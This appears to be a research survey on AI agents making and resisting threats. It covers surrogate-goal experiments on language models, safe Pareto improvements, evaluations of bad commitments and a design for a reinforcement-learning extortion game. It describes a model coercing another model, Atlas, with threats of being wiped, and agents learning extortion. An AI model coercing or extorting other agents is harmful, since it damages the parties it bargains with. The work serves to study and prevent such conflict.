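Fine-tuning produced the closest match, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. We shouldn't conclude much from the order of the top two, because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and in the three-step method this model refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had results. The evidence against the simple prompt is stronger, since it did badly across the models.

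An average squared difference of 0.001 could come from a change of about 3 percentage points in every scenario, or from a change of 32 points in one scenario out of a hundred and none in the others. A threatener who could choose what to say would look for that one scenario. The experiment didn't test this, because GPT-4 had written every threat in advance. The researchers also prepared versions with a subtle or aggressive tone, and an option for the threatener to argue that the target should care about burned money, but their published results don't use them.

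### Side effects

A surrogate goal should change only how an agent responds to surrogate threats. An agent that disliked burned money in general might waste its principal's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested the models on 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. In 950 of these the fire was an accident, and in the other 266 someone planned it, often as performance art. The table summarises the side effects of the three main methods.

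| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to ordinary threats | Changed substantially | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Giving in to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally no increase | No increase |
| Response to burning money without a threat | Changed by just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | Changed by about 9 points | Changed by at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
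| Scores on general ability tests | Fell sharply for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The simple prompt had unpredictable effects even on models of similar ability. Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on the ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores didn't fall. But GPT-4 refused far more often than before when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality.

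The three-step method had the fewest side effects because it passes text to the original model unchanged when the text contains no surrogate threat. The response to such text can change only if the method wrongly detects one. Oesterheld and colleagues favour this method, even though fine-tuning matched the target responses slightly better.

No agent in the experiment learned from repeated play. The model could only give in or refuse, and neither answer had consequences. Some scenarios described people who would meet again, but the model never faced the same threatener twice. Fine-tuning changed the model's policy by training it to imitate example answers, without rewards or penalties.

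The results therefore show that developers can control how a target responds to a new kind of threat, at least when its choices are this simple, but not that threateners would use it. The researchers suggest a more direct test, in which other agents try to extract resources with each kind of threat and the experimenter measures how much they get. They also point out that a real target might do something more complicated, such as running advertisements to counter an attack on its reputation. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

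### Would a threatener accept the substitute?

A threatener has no reason to switch to the surrogate goal unless it believes that the agent cares about that goal. Observing the agent's behaviour might not be enough to convince it. By ordinary statistical standards, a threatener would have to make more than 4,000 threats of each kind to tell reliably whether an agent gives in 50 per cent of the time or 47 per cent. It could do this easily if it had a private copy of the agent to test, but not by making real threats.

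*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements, the wider class of changes to bargaining that leave everyone better off, using promises that others can check afterwards. One such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. If an agent takes one of them, everyone can see that it has broken its promise. A promise to give in to surrogate threats half the time would be much harder to check, because a single refusal is consistent with it.

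DiGiovanni proposes compensating threateners for this uncertainty by letting them lose less when they carry out a surrogate threat than when they carry out the real one. The reduction is measured by α, the threatener's loss from carrying out the real threat divided by the loss from carrying out the surrogate. In the payoff table, α is 2/1.9, or about 1.05. If the agent gives in to the real threat 50 per cent of the time and to the surrogate 47 per cent, the loss from carrying out the surrogate must be about 1.6 for the threatener to do as well with it, which makes α about 1.25.

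The experiment set the two costs equal, so even a slight reluctance to give in to surrogate threats would make the real threat more attractive. A larger α allows for such errors, but it also lowers the cost of making a threat. At a cost of 1.6, a surrogate threat is profitable if the agent gives in more than 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 29 per cent for the real threat. Some agents that were not worth threatening before would therefore become profitable targets.

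A threatener might also threaten both goals at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* recommends choosing a surrogate goal unrelated to the original one, so that a single act can't harm both. For example, preventing murder would be a poor surrogate for staying alive, since a death threat would cover both goals. But even with unrelated goals, a threatener may want to make its threat as large as possible.

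With the payoffs in the table, a threatener would lose 3.9 by carrying out both threats. If the agent gives in to half of all surrogate threats, the threatener would do better to threaten both goals only if this raised the chance of payment above about 61 per cent. If the agent refused when both were threatened, the principal would lose the full 10. The essay suggests that a surrogate goal with no upper limit might be safer, presumably because a threatener who wanted a larger threat could enlarge the harmless one. Burned money has this property, since the threatener can always threaten to burn more.

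### Would surrogate goals encourage more conflict?

People often take more risks when they expect to be protected from the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. If threats are carried out by burning banknotes instead of doing real harm, an agent's designers may let it bargain more aggressively. Other parties would expect this and might refuse to cooperate with the scheme. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that could reassure them.

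Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other party joins the scheme, so the other party has nothing to lose by joining. Foreknowledge independence requires the agent to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other party would stay out. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not the other party joins, but would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known that the other party would stay out. It satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. If the other party does stay out, the scheme has made the agent more aggressive without protecting anyone.

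DiGiovanni is unsure whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, developers may have to adopt a surrogate goal before they decide how hard their agent will bargain. An agent that already dislikes burned money loses something when negotiations fail, so it has a reason to keep its demands reasonable. A developer who sets the demands first, knowing that a failed negotiation will do no real harm, has less reason to limit them.

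The agent itself might also repeat the substitution. Since it cares as much about burned money as about its original goal, it has a reason to adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. If the threatener lost 5 per cent less by carrying out a threat against each new surrogate than against the last, its loss would fall to about 1.2 after ten replacements. Threatening would then benefit it on average if the agent gave in more than about 19 per cent of the time.

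One answer is to give the agent a rule instead of a goal. DiGiovanni notes that an agent can give in equally often to both kinds of threat without changing its preferences. In the three-step method, for example, the model treats a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat without coming to value the money. An agent with only such a rule would have no reason to protect the surrogate. But outsiders may find a rule harder to trust. DiGiovanni wants to study whether a principal could reassure others by giving an AI system a surrogate goal and letting it do all the bargaining, since the others would then only have to check the goal.

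Agents may also fail to agree on which safe Pareto improvement to use, which would recreate the bargaining problem. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues published conditions under which agents would each choose the same one. Among other things, their result assumes that agents commit at the same time, that they can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and that an agent doesn't expect others to bargain harder against it because it takes part. Because of these assumptions, which DiGiovanni now wants to relax or better understand, the theory doesn't yet show that real agents would accept surrogate goals.

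### Evaluating commitments that rule out safer bargaining

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether current models would make commitments that prevent safe Pareto improvements later. In DiGiovanni's example of how a commitment could go wrong, two AI systems each create a successor that must demand 60 per cent of a resource, and neither can see what the other has done until both have committed. Promising to withdraw the demand if there is a conflict might not help, because each system may fear that the other would exploit that promise.

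The planned evaluations cover what models do and how they reason. A model fails if it endorses a commitment of this kind, even when a user asks for one, or if it doesn't suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable. It also fails if it makes obvious mistakes about the concept after reading an explanation, is overconfident about questions that experts dispute, or makes a high-stakes decision without gathering relevant information when it has time to.

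Some bad commitments could come from developers rather than models. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval, which seems sensible. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for this case would let it adopt one, but the exception would have to be narrow because the prohibition also helps stop an agent from replacing one surrogate goal with another.

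*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for the tests, the next steps and roughly which failures are unambiguously bad. The Center's mid-2026 update mentions a brief report on the initial work but gives no failure rates. DiGiovanni's agenda cites what it calls anecdotal evidence that current models have mostly been poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material. It also says that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

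DiGiovanni plans to test whether models do better when the prompt includes material about safe Pareto improvements. If the material fixes a failure, the model probably lacked the relevant knowledge. If the model understands the material but still endorses the commitment, it may have a stronger tendency to make such commitments. Either way, the test would not show how the model's behaviour would change after it had suffered the results of a bad commitment.

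### When the model makes the threat

When a language model acts as the threatener in an experiment, researchers have to establish where the threat came from. Ozerov, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this question about an experiment in which one model could coerce another, called Atlas. The first model's messages told Atlas to perform a task in order to keep running. Ozerov suggested that this might not be a threat, because if the model believed that someone else would wipe Atlas for failing, it might have been trying to help. This is Nozick's distinction between a threat and a warning.

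The scenario itself may also have suggested the threat. Ozerov asked what the coercive messages looked like in the condition that didn't mention wiping Atlas. If the model mentioned wiping only when the idea was in its instructions, the experimenter would have supplied an important part of the threat. If the model came up with the idea on its own, pretrained knowledge would be a more likely source, although the instructions might still have encouraged coercion.

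If a model's first message contains a threat, the model can't have learned to make it from the target's response, because the target hasn't responded yet. A model that makes threats only after polite requests fail might be responding to the consequences, though it could also be following a familiar pattern from its training text. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by making threats succeed for some models and fail for others, then comparing how often they threaten later in the same conversation.

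Anthropic gives rough frequencies for the failures it finds in its own audits, but warns that it deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to the models it tested. A model with a lower rate might behave just as badly in a scenario tailored to it. The rates therefore don't show how often a model would make threats in ordinary use, and they are only weak evidence that one model is more inclined to threaten than another.

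Ozerov also wanted to give the coercing model a tool that would actually wipe Atlas. The experimenter could then measure how often the model carries out its threat after a refusal, and identify models that never do. Some models might wipe Atlas before demanding anything, which would be harmful but wouldn't be a threat. Ozerov also asked whether a model that had wiped one copy of Atlas would tell the next copy about it. A copy with no memory of the earlier one could learn of the threatener's reputation only from that message, and would have to decide whether to believe it.

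## Why have so few threat environments been built, and what would one need?

A researcher can test a language model on threats by writing a scenario. Agents that learn only from rewards instead need an environment, a program that determines what each agent can observe, what it can do and what reward it gets. To study threats, the environment must let one agent demand something, let the other refuse, and then let the first do harm that also reduces its own reward.

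The claim that threat environments are scarce applies mainly to the general collections of games that researchers share. Bengal and Lazebnik's simulation of academic authorship is a threat environment, but they built it to study authorship, and a fixed rule chose what each agent demanded.

### What the shared collections contain

Melting Pot may be the largest of these, with more than 50 games and over 250 test scenarios. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues believed it was the biggest open-source benchmark for general-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss (*Melting Pot 2.0*, 2022). It includes repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky, as well as games about harvesting, cleaning, cooking and hunting. None of the games' titles refers to threats, ransom or extortion. The original aim was to cover the types of strategic situation that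 researchers commonly study (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021), so the collection will tend to leave out those that few people study.

Other suites contain many of the same games. *SocialJax* has versions of the coin-collecting, harvesting, cleaning and mining games. *JaxMARL* includes the Coin Game, the cooking game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi and a simplified version of StarCraft. Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* compares environments by properties such as whether the agents cooperate and how much they can observe, but this comparison wouldn't help a researcher find a threat game.

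*marltoolbox*, a toolbox for studying bargaining between learning agents, is a more promising place to look. It appears to be the repository the Center on Long-Term Risk announced in 2021, since it has the same purpose and includes tools for comparing self-play with cross-play. Its examples use the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and an asymmetric Coin Game. The developers' wish list included a repeated Ultimatum Game, which would have come close to a threat game because a player who rejects a low offer gives up their own share to punish the proposer.

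These lists are only weak evidence that nothing suitable exists. OpenSpiel, a separate collection that the *marltoolbox* developers hoped to connect to, could contain a threat game, and so could the code behind individual papers. Titles are also an unreliable guide, because an implicit threat is possible whenever one agent can harm another and wants something from it.

### Games that come close

Allelopathic Harvest, one of the Melting Pot games, gives agents an unusually good opportunity for implicit threats. Sixteen players share a field of red, green and blue berries. By default, half of them prefer red berries and half prefer green. A player gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates the field, so the players who prefer red benefit if the others give in and plant red, and vice versa.

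Players also have a beam that freezes anyone it hits for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps removes the victim for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. A player who prefers red could use the beam on anyone who plants green until they switch, and could see who had complied because planting a berry turns a player that colour.

The attacker gives up very little to inflict this harm, though. It uses a turn to fire the beam and then has to wait four steps before firing again, but it loses no points. It may even gain, because a frozen rival can't eat berries. Agapiou and colleagues note that players could use the beam either to punish others or to compete for food. An experimenter who saw a player attack someone planting green would have to work out which of the two the attacker was doing.

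The same difficulty arises in Territory: Inside Out, another Melting Pot game, in which players claim walls by painting them. One hit immobilises a player and a second eliminates it (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025). Eliminating a rival presumably leaves more wall to claim, so an agent could learn to attack without demanding anything.

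Some games have a concession but no harm. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) cites several papers on agents that transfer rewards to one another, including Lupu and Precup's work on gifting. Reward transfers could provide the payment in a threat game, but the designer would have to add a harmful action. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk*, agents try to agree on, for example, how to divide a sum of money, and get a predetermined outcome if they fail. Either agent can refuse to agree, but neither controls how bad that outcome is.

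*Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* (Kretchmer and Crandall) uses the Junior High Game with ten players, who each start with a popularity of 100. In every round, a player divides its tokens between keeping, giving and attacking. Gifts raise the recipient's popularity, attacks steal popularity, and kept tokens help defend against attacks.

Two of the ten players followed a script that, after the first round, used all their tokens to attack the weakest player outside their pair, whatever that player had done. No concession could prevent these attacks, so the "threats" in the paper's title are dangers, and the scripted players are more like robbers than extortionists.

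The other eight used strategies that the researchers had evolved over 200 generations. In the basic version of the experiment, strategies evolved alongside randomly chosen partners kept 81 per cent of their tokens and ended with an average popularity of 81. Strategies evolved in groups of identical copies kept only 44 per cent and reached an average popularity of 149. Both kinds reduced more than 90 per cent of the attackers to almost no popularity. When a strategy plays among copies of itself, protecting a neighbour improves its own score, which may be why these groups needed to rely less on individual defence.

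Some of the players could also send messages to invite others to join a group, say how they were using their tokens, accuse someone, express fear, or agree or disagree. A player who says "I am attacking Charlie with 3 tokens" announces harm but gives Charlie no way to avoid it. To turn this into a threat game, a researcher could add a conditional message, replace the scripted players with ones that spare anyone who gives them tokens, and make attacks destroy popularity without transferring it to the attacker.

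### Documented reasons and likely ones

In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk gave some general reasons why its subject had been neglected. Researchers who trained several agents together had mostly studied purely competitive or purely cooperative games. People interested in AI safety had little expertise in multi-agent systems, probably because the subject draws on more fields and because safety research had focused on a single agent or on one agent and a human. These reasons help explain why there was little work on bargaining of any kind, but they aren't specific to threats.

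A technical limitation once hindered threat games in particular, but it can't explain why they are still missing. The first version of Melting Pot fully supported only symmetric games, in which every player has the same observations and actions, so a game with one designated threatener and one designated target didn't fit. Agapiou and colleagues added separate roles in 2022. Even before then, a designer could have built a symmetric threat game by giving both players the power to attack and to pay.

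The remaining explanations are inferences. The most obvious is that a threat game would often produce a dull result, because a naive learner tends to stop carrying out threats that lower its own reward, and the agents end up ignoring each other. But designers do keep games that their algorithms fail at. Coins is still in the suite even though none of the methods that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate in it. The difference may be that a failure to cooperate gives researchers something to improve, while few researchers want to make agents better at extortion.

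Successful extortion is also hard to see in the usual scores. Melting Pot's main measure is the average reward of the agents under test. If a threatener and its target are both under test and the target pays 5, the gain and loss cancel, and the average is the same as if nobody had made a threat. This might explain why researchers would overlook extortion, but it doesn't make extortion much harder to study, because a program can easily count payments and attacks. Agapiou and colleagues themselves suggest additional measures, such as inequality and the effect on other players.

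A sceptic could also object that the designer decides the outcome in advance by including or omitting a commitment device. This is a good objection to an experiment that tests only one version. An experimenter can answer it by varying the device and measuring how much the outcome changes.

Threat environments seem to be rare because researchers have generally neglected them and standard algorithms would probably produce dull results, although nobody has tested this explanation by asking the designers. They may also not want to train threateners, a concern Clifton raised about the subject of his own agenda. That is probably not the main reason, because researchers working on opponent shaping deliberately rewarded agents for exploiting others, and their results included extortion.

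### The grid world proposed under Christiano's post

In the discussion of Christiano's essay on implicit extortion, a commenter proposed a simple environment with two agents, M and T. M can take an action that lowers both agents' payoffs by 100, and T can take one that raises M's payoff by 100 and lowers T's by 10. The commenter wanted to see whether M would learn to extort T under existing algorithms, and under what conditions T would learn to defend itself.

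The table shows the rewards for the main outcomes, along with a modified version discussed below.

| Outcome | Proposed: T, M | Proposed: total | Modified: T, M | Modified: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T refuses, M does nothing | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| T pays, M does nothing | −10, 100 | 90 | −10, 8 | −2 |
| T refuses, M attacks | −100, −100 | −200 | −20, −4 | −24 |

These numbers make extortion very attractive to a threatener that can commit to carrying out its threats. T should pay if it expects an attack after more than one refusal in ten, and M profits from attacking after every refusal as long as T pays more than half the time. By Christiano's arithmetic, M could profit from a target that refused nine times in ten by punishing only a fraction of the refusals.

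However, a payment raises the agents' total reward by 90. A researcher who measured cooperation by total reward would score successful extortion at 90 and peace at 0. With Melting Pot's average, the scores would be 45 and 0. By either measure, the pair would appear more cooperative as M became better at extorting T.

The problem can affect behaviour as well as scores. Agapiou and colleagues trained some of their agents to maximise the group's average reward. A target trained this way would gain 45 from each payment even if M had no means of attack, so its payments would not be evidence of how it responds to threats. The surplus also makes an ordinary trade possible. If M could return 55 of the 100 it received, both agents would gain 45 and T would have a reason to pay without being threatened.

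Making the transfer wasteful removes the confound. If T still loses 10 by paying but M receives only 8, the payment lowers their combined reward by 2, so it no longer looks like cooperation and leaves no surplus for a trade. An agent that maximises the group's reward has no reason to pay unless it expects an attack.

M's loss from attacking also has to change. If it remained 100, attacking after every refusal would be profitable only if T paid more than 93 per cent of the time. If M loses 4 instead, T needs to pay only more than a third of the time. If T loses 20 in an attack, it should pay when it expects M to attack after more than half its refusals. The players' combined payoff is then highest under peace, lower under successful extortion, and much lower still when M carries out a threat.

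Even with these changes, two naive learners would probably not produce extortion. At the start, M attacks roughly at random, so T learns that it loses 10 by paying and gets attacked anyway, while M learns that it loses 4 by attacking. T should stop paying and M should stop attacking before T has learned any connection between refusing and being attacked. Extortion is even less likely with the original numbers, because M loses 100 with each attack and, after discounting, needs more than one extra payment later to recover it.

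The grid also adds a complication, because the agents would first have to learn to move around. An M that never threatened T might simply have failed to learn how to reach it. The grid would be more realistic than a choice between two buttons, since T could run away or hide, but it seems better to begin with buttons and add the grid once the basic behaviour is clear.

### How separately trained agents fell into conflict

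The experiment that compared LOLA agents from the same training run and from different runs was part of a larger study, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021). The study used two learning algorithms and four games: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game, and two new bargaining games in which the players disagree about how to cooperate.

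In their asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, the pair with the largest product. Reasonable principles therefore recommend different outcomes. The researchers use the term "normative disagreement" for a conflict between agents trained on different principles.

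The asymmetric Coin Game raises the same problem on a grid. The players must reach a cooperation coin together to collect it, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each player can also collect a disagreement coin of its own colour. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total. Under a principle that also includes equality, the disadvantaged player can take a disagreement coin from time to time.

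The researchers' second algorithm, amTFT, adapts tit for tat to games like this. It trains one policy to maximise a chosen measure of welfare and another to punish. During play, it follows the first policy until the other agent appears to defect, then punishes for a while. The original algorithm punished by acting selfishly, but Stastny and colleagues replaced this with a policy that minimises the other agent's reward.

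In the asymmetric Coin Game, the punishing agent can wait where it is and stop anyone from collecting coins, including its own disagreement coin. It gives up reward to harm an agent that hasn't behaved as required, an option that the games in the general suites mostly lack. But the designers supplied the rule for when to punish, so the game doesn't show that an agent would learn one.

In the LOLA runs of Bach or Stravinsky, some pairs settled on payoffs of 4 and 1 and others on 2 and 2. When agents from different runs met, those that had settled on different composers kept failing to match and got nothing.

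Stastny and colleagues tested amTFT in the asymmetric Coin Game by pairing agents from different runs. They scored each pair on a scale where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best result under at least one of the two agents' principles. Two agents that both maximised total reward scored 0.82. When one of them was paired with an agent that also valued equality, the score fell to 0.12, but with the roles swapped, the same principles scored 0.92. The roles probably matter because cooperation breaks down only when the disadvantaged player expects to take a disagreement coin and its partner treats this as defection. The researchers did observe amTFT punishing agents that were only following another reasonable principle.

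They then gave agents a set of acceptable principles and let them switch when the other agent seemed to follow a different one. In the worst pairing, making this change to one agent raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. But an agent that accepts several principles will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between avoiding conflict and avoiding exploitation. A target of extortion faces a similar choice between giving in and holding out.

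Clifton's threat game also fits their definition of a bargaining problem, because its players prefer different equilibria. In the grid world with its original rewards, maximising the total requires T to pay. If M used amTFT with this goal, it would treat T's refusal as defection and respond by attacking, which amounts to extorting T in the name of cooperation. If the rewards are changed so that the transfer is wasteful, maximising the total requires T not to pay, so M has no payment to enforce.

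The study's numbers are less certain because the researchers discarded some runs and chose their training settings by performance in self-play. The discarded runs included those in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky where agents trained to maximise the total had learned the equal outcome instead. These choices make sense for a study of whether well-trained agents can cooperate with strangers. But a study of whether agents learn to threaten should report every run, because discarding runs where they did not would bias the answer.

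### Training threateners and targets separately

An experimenter who tests agents only with their training partners could miss a lot. In a hypothetical experiment, ten pairs of agents train on Clifton's threat game. In five runs, the threatener learns to threaten and the target learns to pay. In the other five, the threatener learns not to threaten and the target learns to refuse. As in Clifton's payoff table, the threatener is committed to harming a target that refuses its threat. If the experimenter then pairs every threatener with every target, some threateners that learned to threaten will meet targets that learned to refuse, and will carry out their threats.

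| | Same run | Different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 10 | 90 |
| Pairs in which the threatener executes the threat | 0 | 25 |
| Target's average payoff | −2.5 | −3.9 |
| Threatener's average payoff | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Harm occurs in more than a quarter of the pairs from different runs. This is the more relevant figure if, as Stastny and colleagues assume, different companies train their systems independently and the systems first interact after deployment.

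Testing across runs can also show whether the threatener's or the target's behaviour is responsible for the payments, which testing only the original pairs can't. If one threatener gets payments from all ten targets, it has probably learned something that works in general. If it gets them only from the target it trained with, that target may have learned an unusual weakness.

A more demanding approach is to train each role against varied opponents from the start. Targets would meet threateners that always carry out their threats, threateners that bluff, and agents that attack at random. Threateners would meet targets that pay, targets that refuse, and targets that are still learning. A target trained with only one partner could learn to pay everyone, or to refuse everyone, and still look well adapted to that partner.

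Some tools for this already exist. Agapiou and colleagues created test opponents by training an agent in several simple behaviours and writing a short program to switch between them. One of their agents cleans the river only if others are cleaning. The same technique could produce an agent that attacks only those who refuse to pay. *marltoolbox* has functions for training an agent to exploit a fixed policy. These could be used to test how easily a trained target gives in.

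Agents don't continue training during Melting Pot's tests, so a target could respond to an unfamiliar implicit threat only if it had already learned to recognise one from the events of a single game. To study implicit threats against a naive target, the experimenter has to change the test procedure to let the target keep learning, and record what happens as it learns.

### A minimal specification

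The specification below draws on the results and problems discussed so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are only one reasonable choice.

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Actions | The threatener demands payment or stays silent. The target pays or refuses. The threatener then attacks or holds back. |
| Payoffs | Paying: −10 for the target, 8 for the threatener. An attack: −20 for the target, −4 for the threatener. |
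| Memory | Both players see all moves in the previous round. In a second version, the target also sees how often the threatener has backed down. |
| Horizon | After each round, the game continues with probability 0.9. In a second version, it lasts exactly ten rounds and both players see the round number. |
| Commitment | Neither player can commit, only the threatener can, only the target can, or both can. Commitment costs 1. |
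| Learners | Each role uses a naive learner or an opponent-shaping learner, in all four combinations, with at least ten runs of each. |

The threatener has to be able to attack whether the target pays or refuses, and even when it has made no demand. Otherwise the rules would make harm depend on refusal, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the threatener had learned to make that connection itself. The demand has no effect on the payoffs, so agents have to learn what it means. Removing the demand gives a version for studying implicit threats.

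With these payoffs, a threatener that expects one attack to secure payment in every later round should be willing to attack if its discount factor is at least 1/3. A target that expects one refusal to end the demands should be willing to refuse if its discount factor is at least 1/2. A continuation probability of 0.9 is high enough for both and gives an average of ten rounds. If the learning algorithm also discounts rewards by 0.9 a round, the effective discount factor is 0.81, so the experimenter needs to report both the continuation probability and the algorithm's discount factor.

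In the version with exactly ten rounds, reasoning backward from the last round rules out both attacks and payments. Comparing it with the other version tests whether agents take later rounds into account at all. If they behave the same way in both, habits from training probably explain their behaviour better than any calculation about later rounds.

A threatener's commitment forces it to attack after a refusal and to hold back after a payment, and the target sees the commitment before it chooses. With its cost of 1, committing pays if the target gives in with probability q and

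8q − 4(1 − q) − 1 > 0,

which means that q must be above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. A target's commitment forces it to refuse. When both players can commit, the experimenter should vary who gets the first opportunity, since moving first may decide the outcome. Comparing the four versions shows how much of any extortion comes from the device.

An opponent-shaping threatener's reward has to cover many games against the same learning target, as in the M-FOS experiments. An opponent-shaping target's success has to be measured over an equally long period, because a target that can influence what the threatener learns might gain by refusing until the demands stop.

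The experiment needs at least three control conditions. In the first, the threatener can't attack, so any payments must come from exploration or something else in the target's training. In the second, the target is attacked at times recorded from another game, so the amount of harm stays similar but no longer depends on whether the target refuses. In the third, paying costs the target 10 and gives the threatener 100, as in the commenter's proposal. Comparing this with the main version shows how much a mutually profitable transfer changes the results. After training, the experimenter can run the identification tests, such as forcing refusals, on saved copies of the agents.

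The results should include four separate scores. The demand score is the share of rounds in which the threatener demands payment. The execution score is the share of refused demands that lead to an attack, reported with the number of refusals. The concession score is the share of demands the target meets. The lost-value score is the total reward both players give up compared with peace, which is 2 for each payment and 24 for each attack, plus any reward they give up to make commitments.

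None of these would be enough alone. Suppose the target in one pair pays in 60 per cent of rounds and is never attacked, while the target in another never pays and is attacked in 5 per cent of rounds. In the first pair, the target loses 6 a round and the threatener gains 4.8. In the second, the target loses 1 and the threatener loses 0.2. Both pairs lose a total of 1.2 a round, so the lost-value score would be the same for steady extortion and occasional failed threats.

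An experimenter worried about producing capable threateners could begin with scripted ones. One script would attack after every refusal, another would demand payment but never attack, and a third would attack at random. Experiments with these scripts would show how different targets learn to pay or resist, and whether their resistance carries over to a new threatener. They couldn't show whether an agent would learn to carry out threats on its own, so the experimenter would still have to decide whether that question justifies training a threatener.
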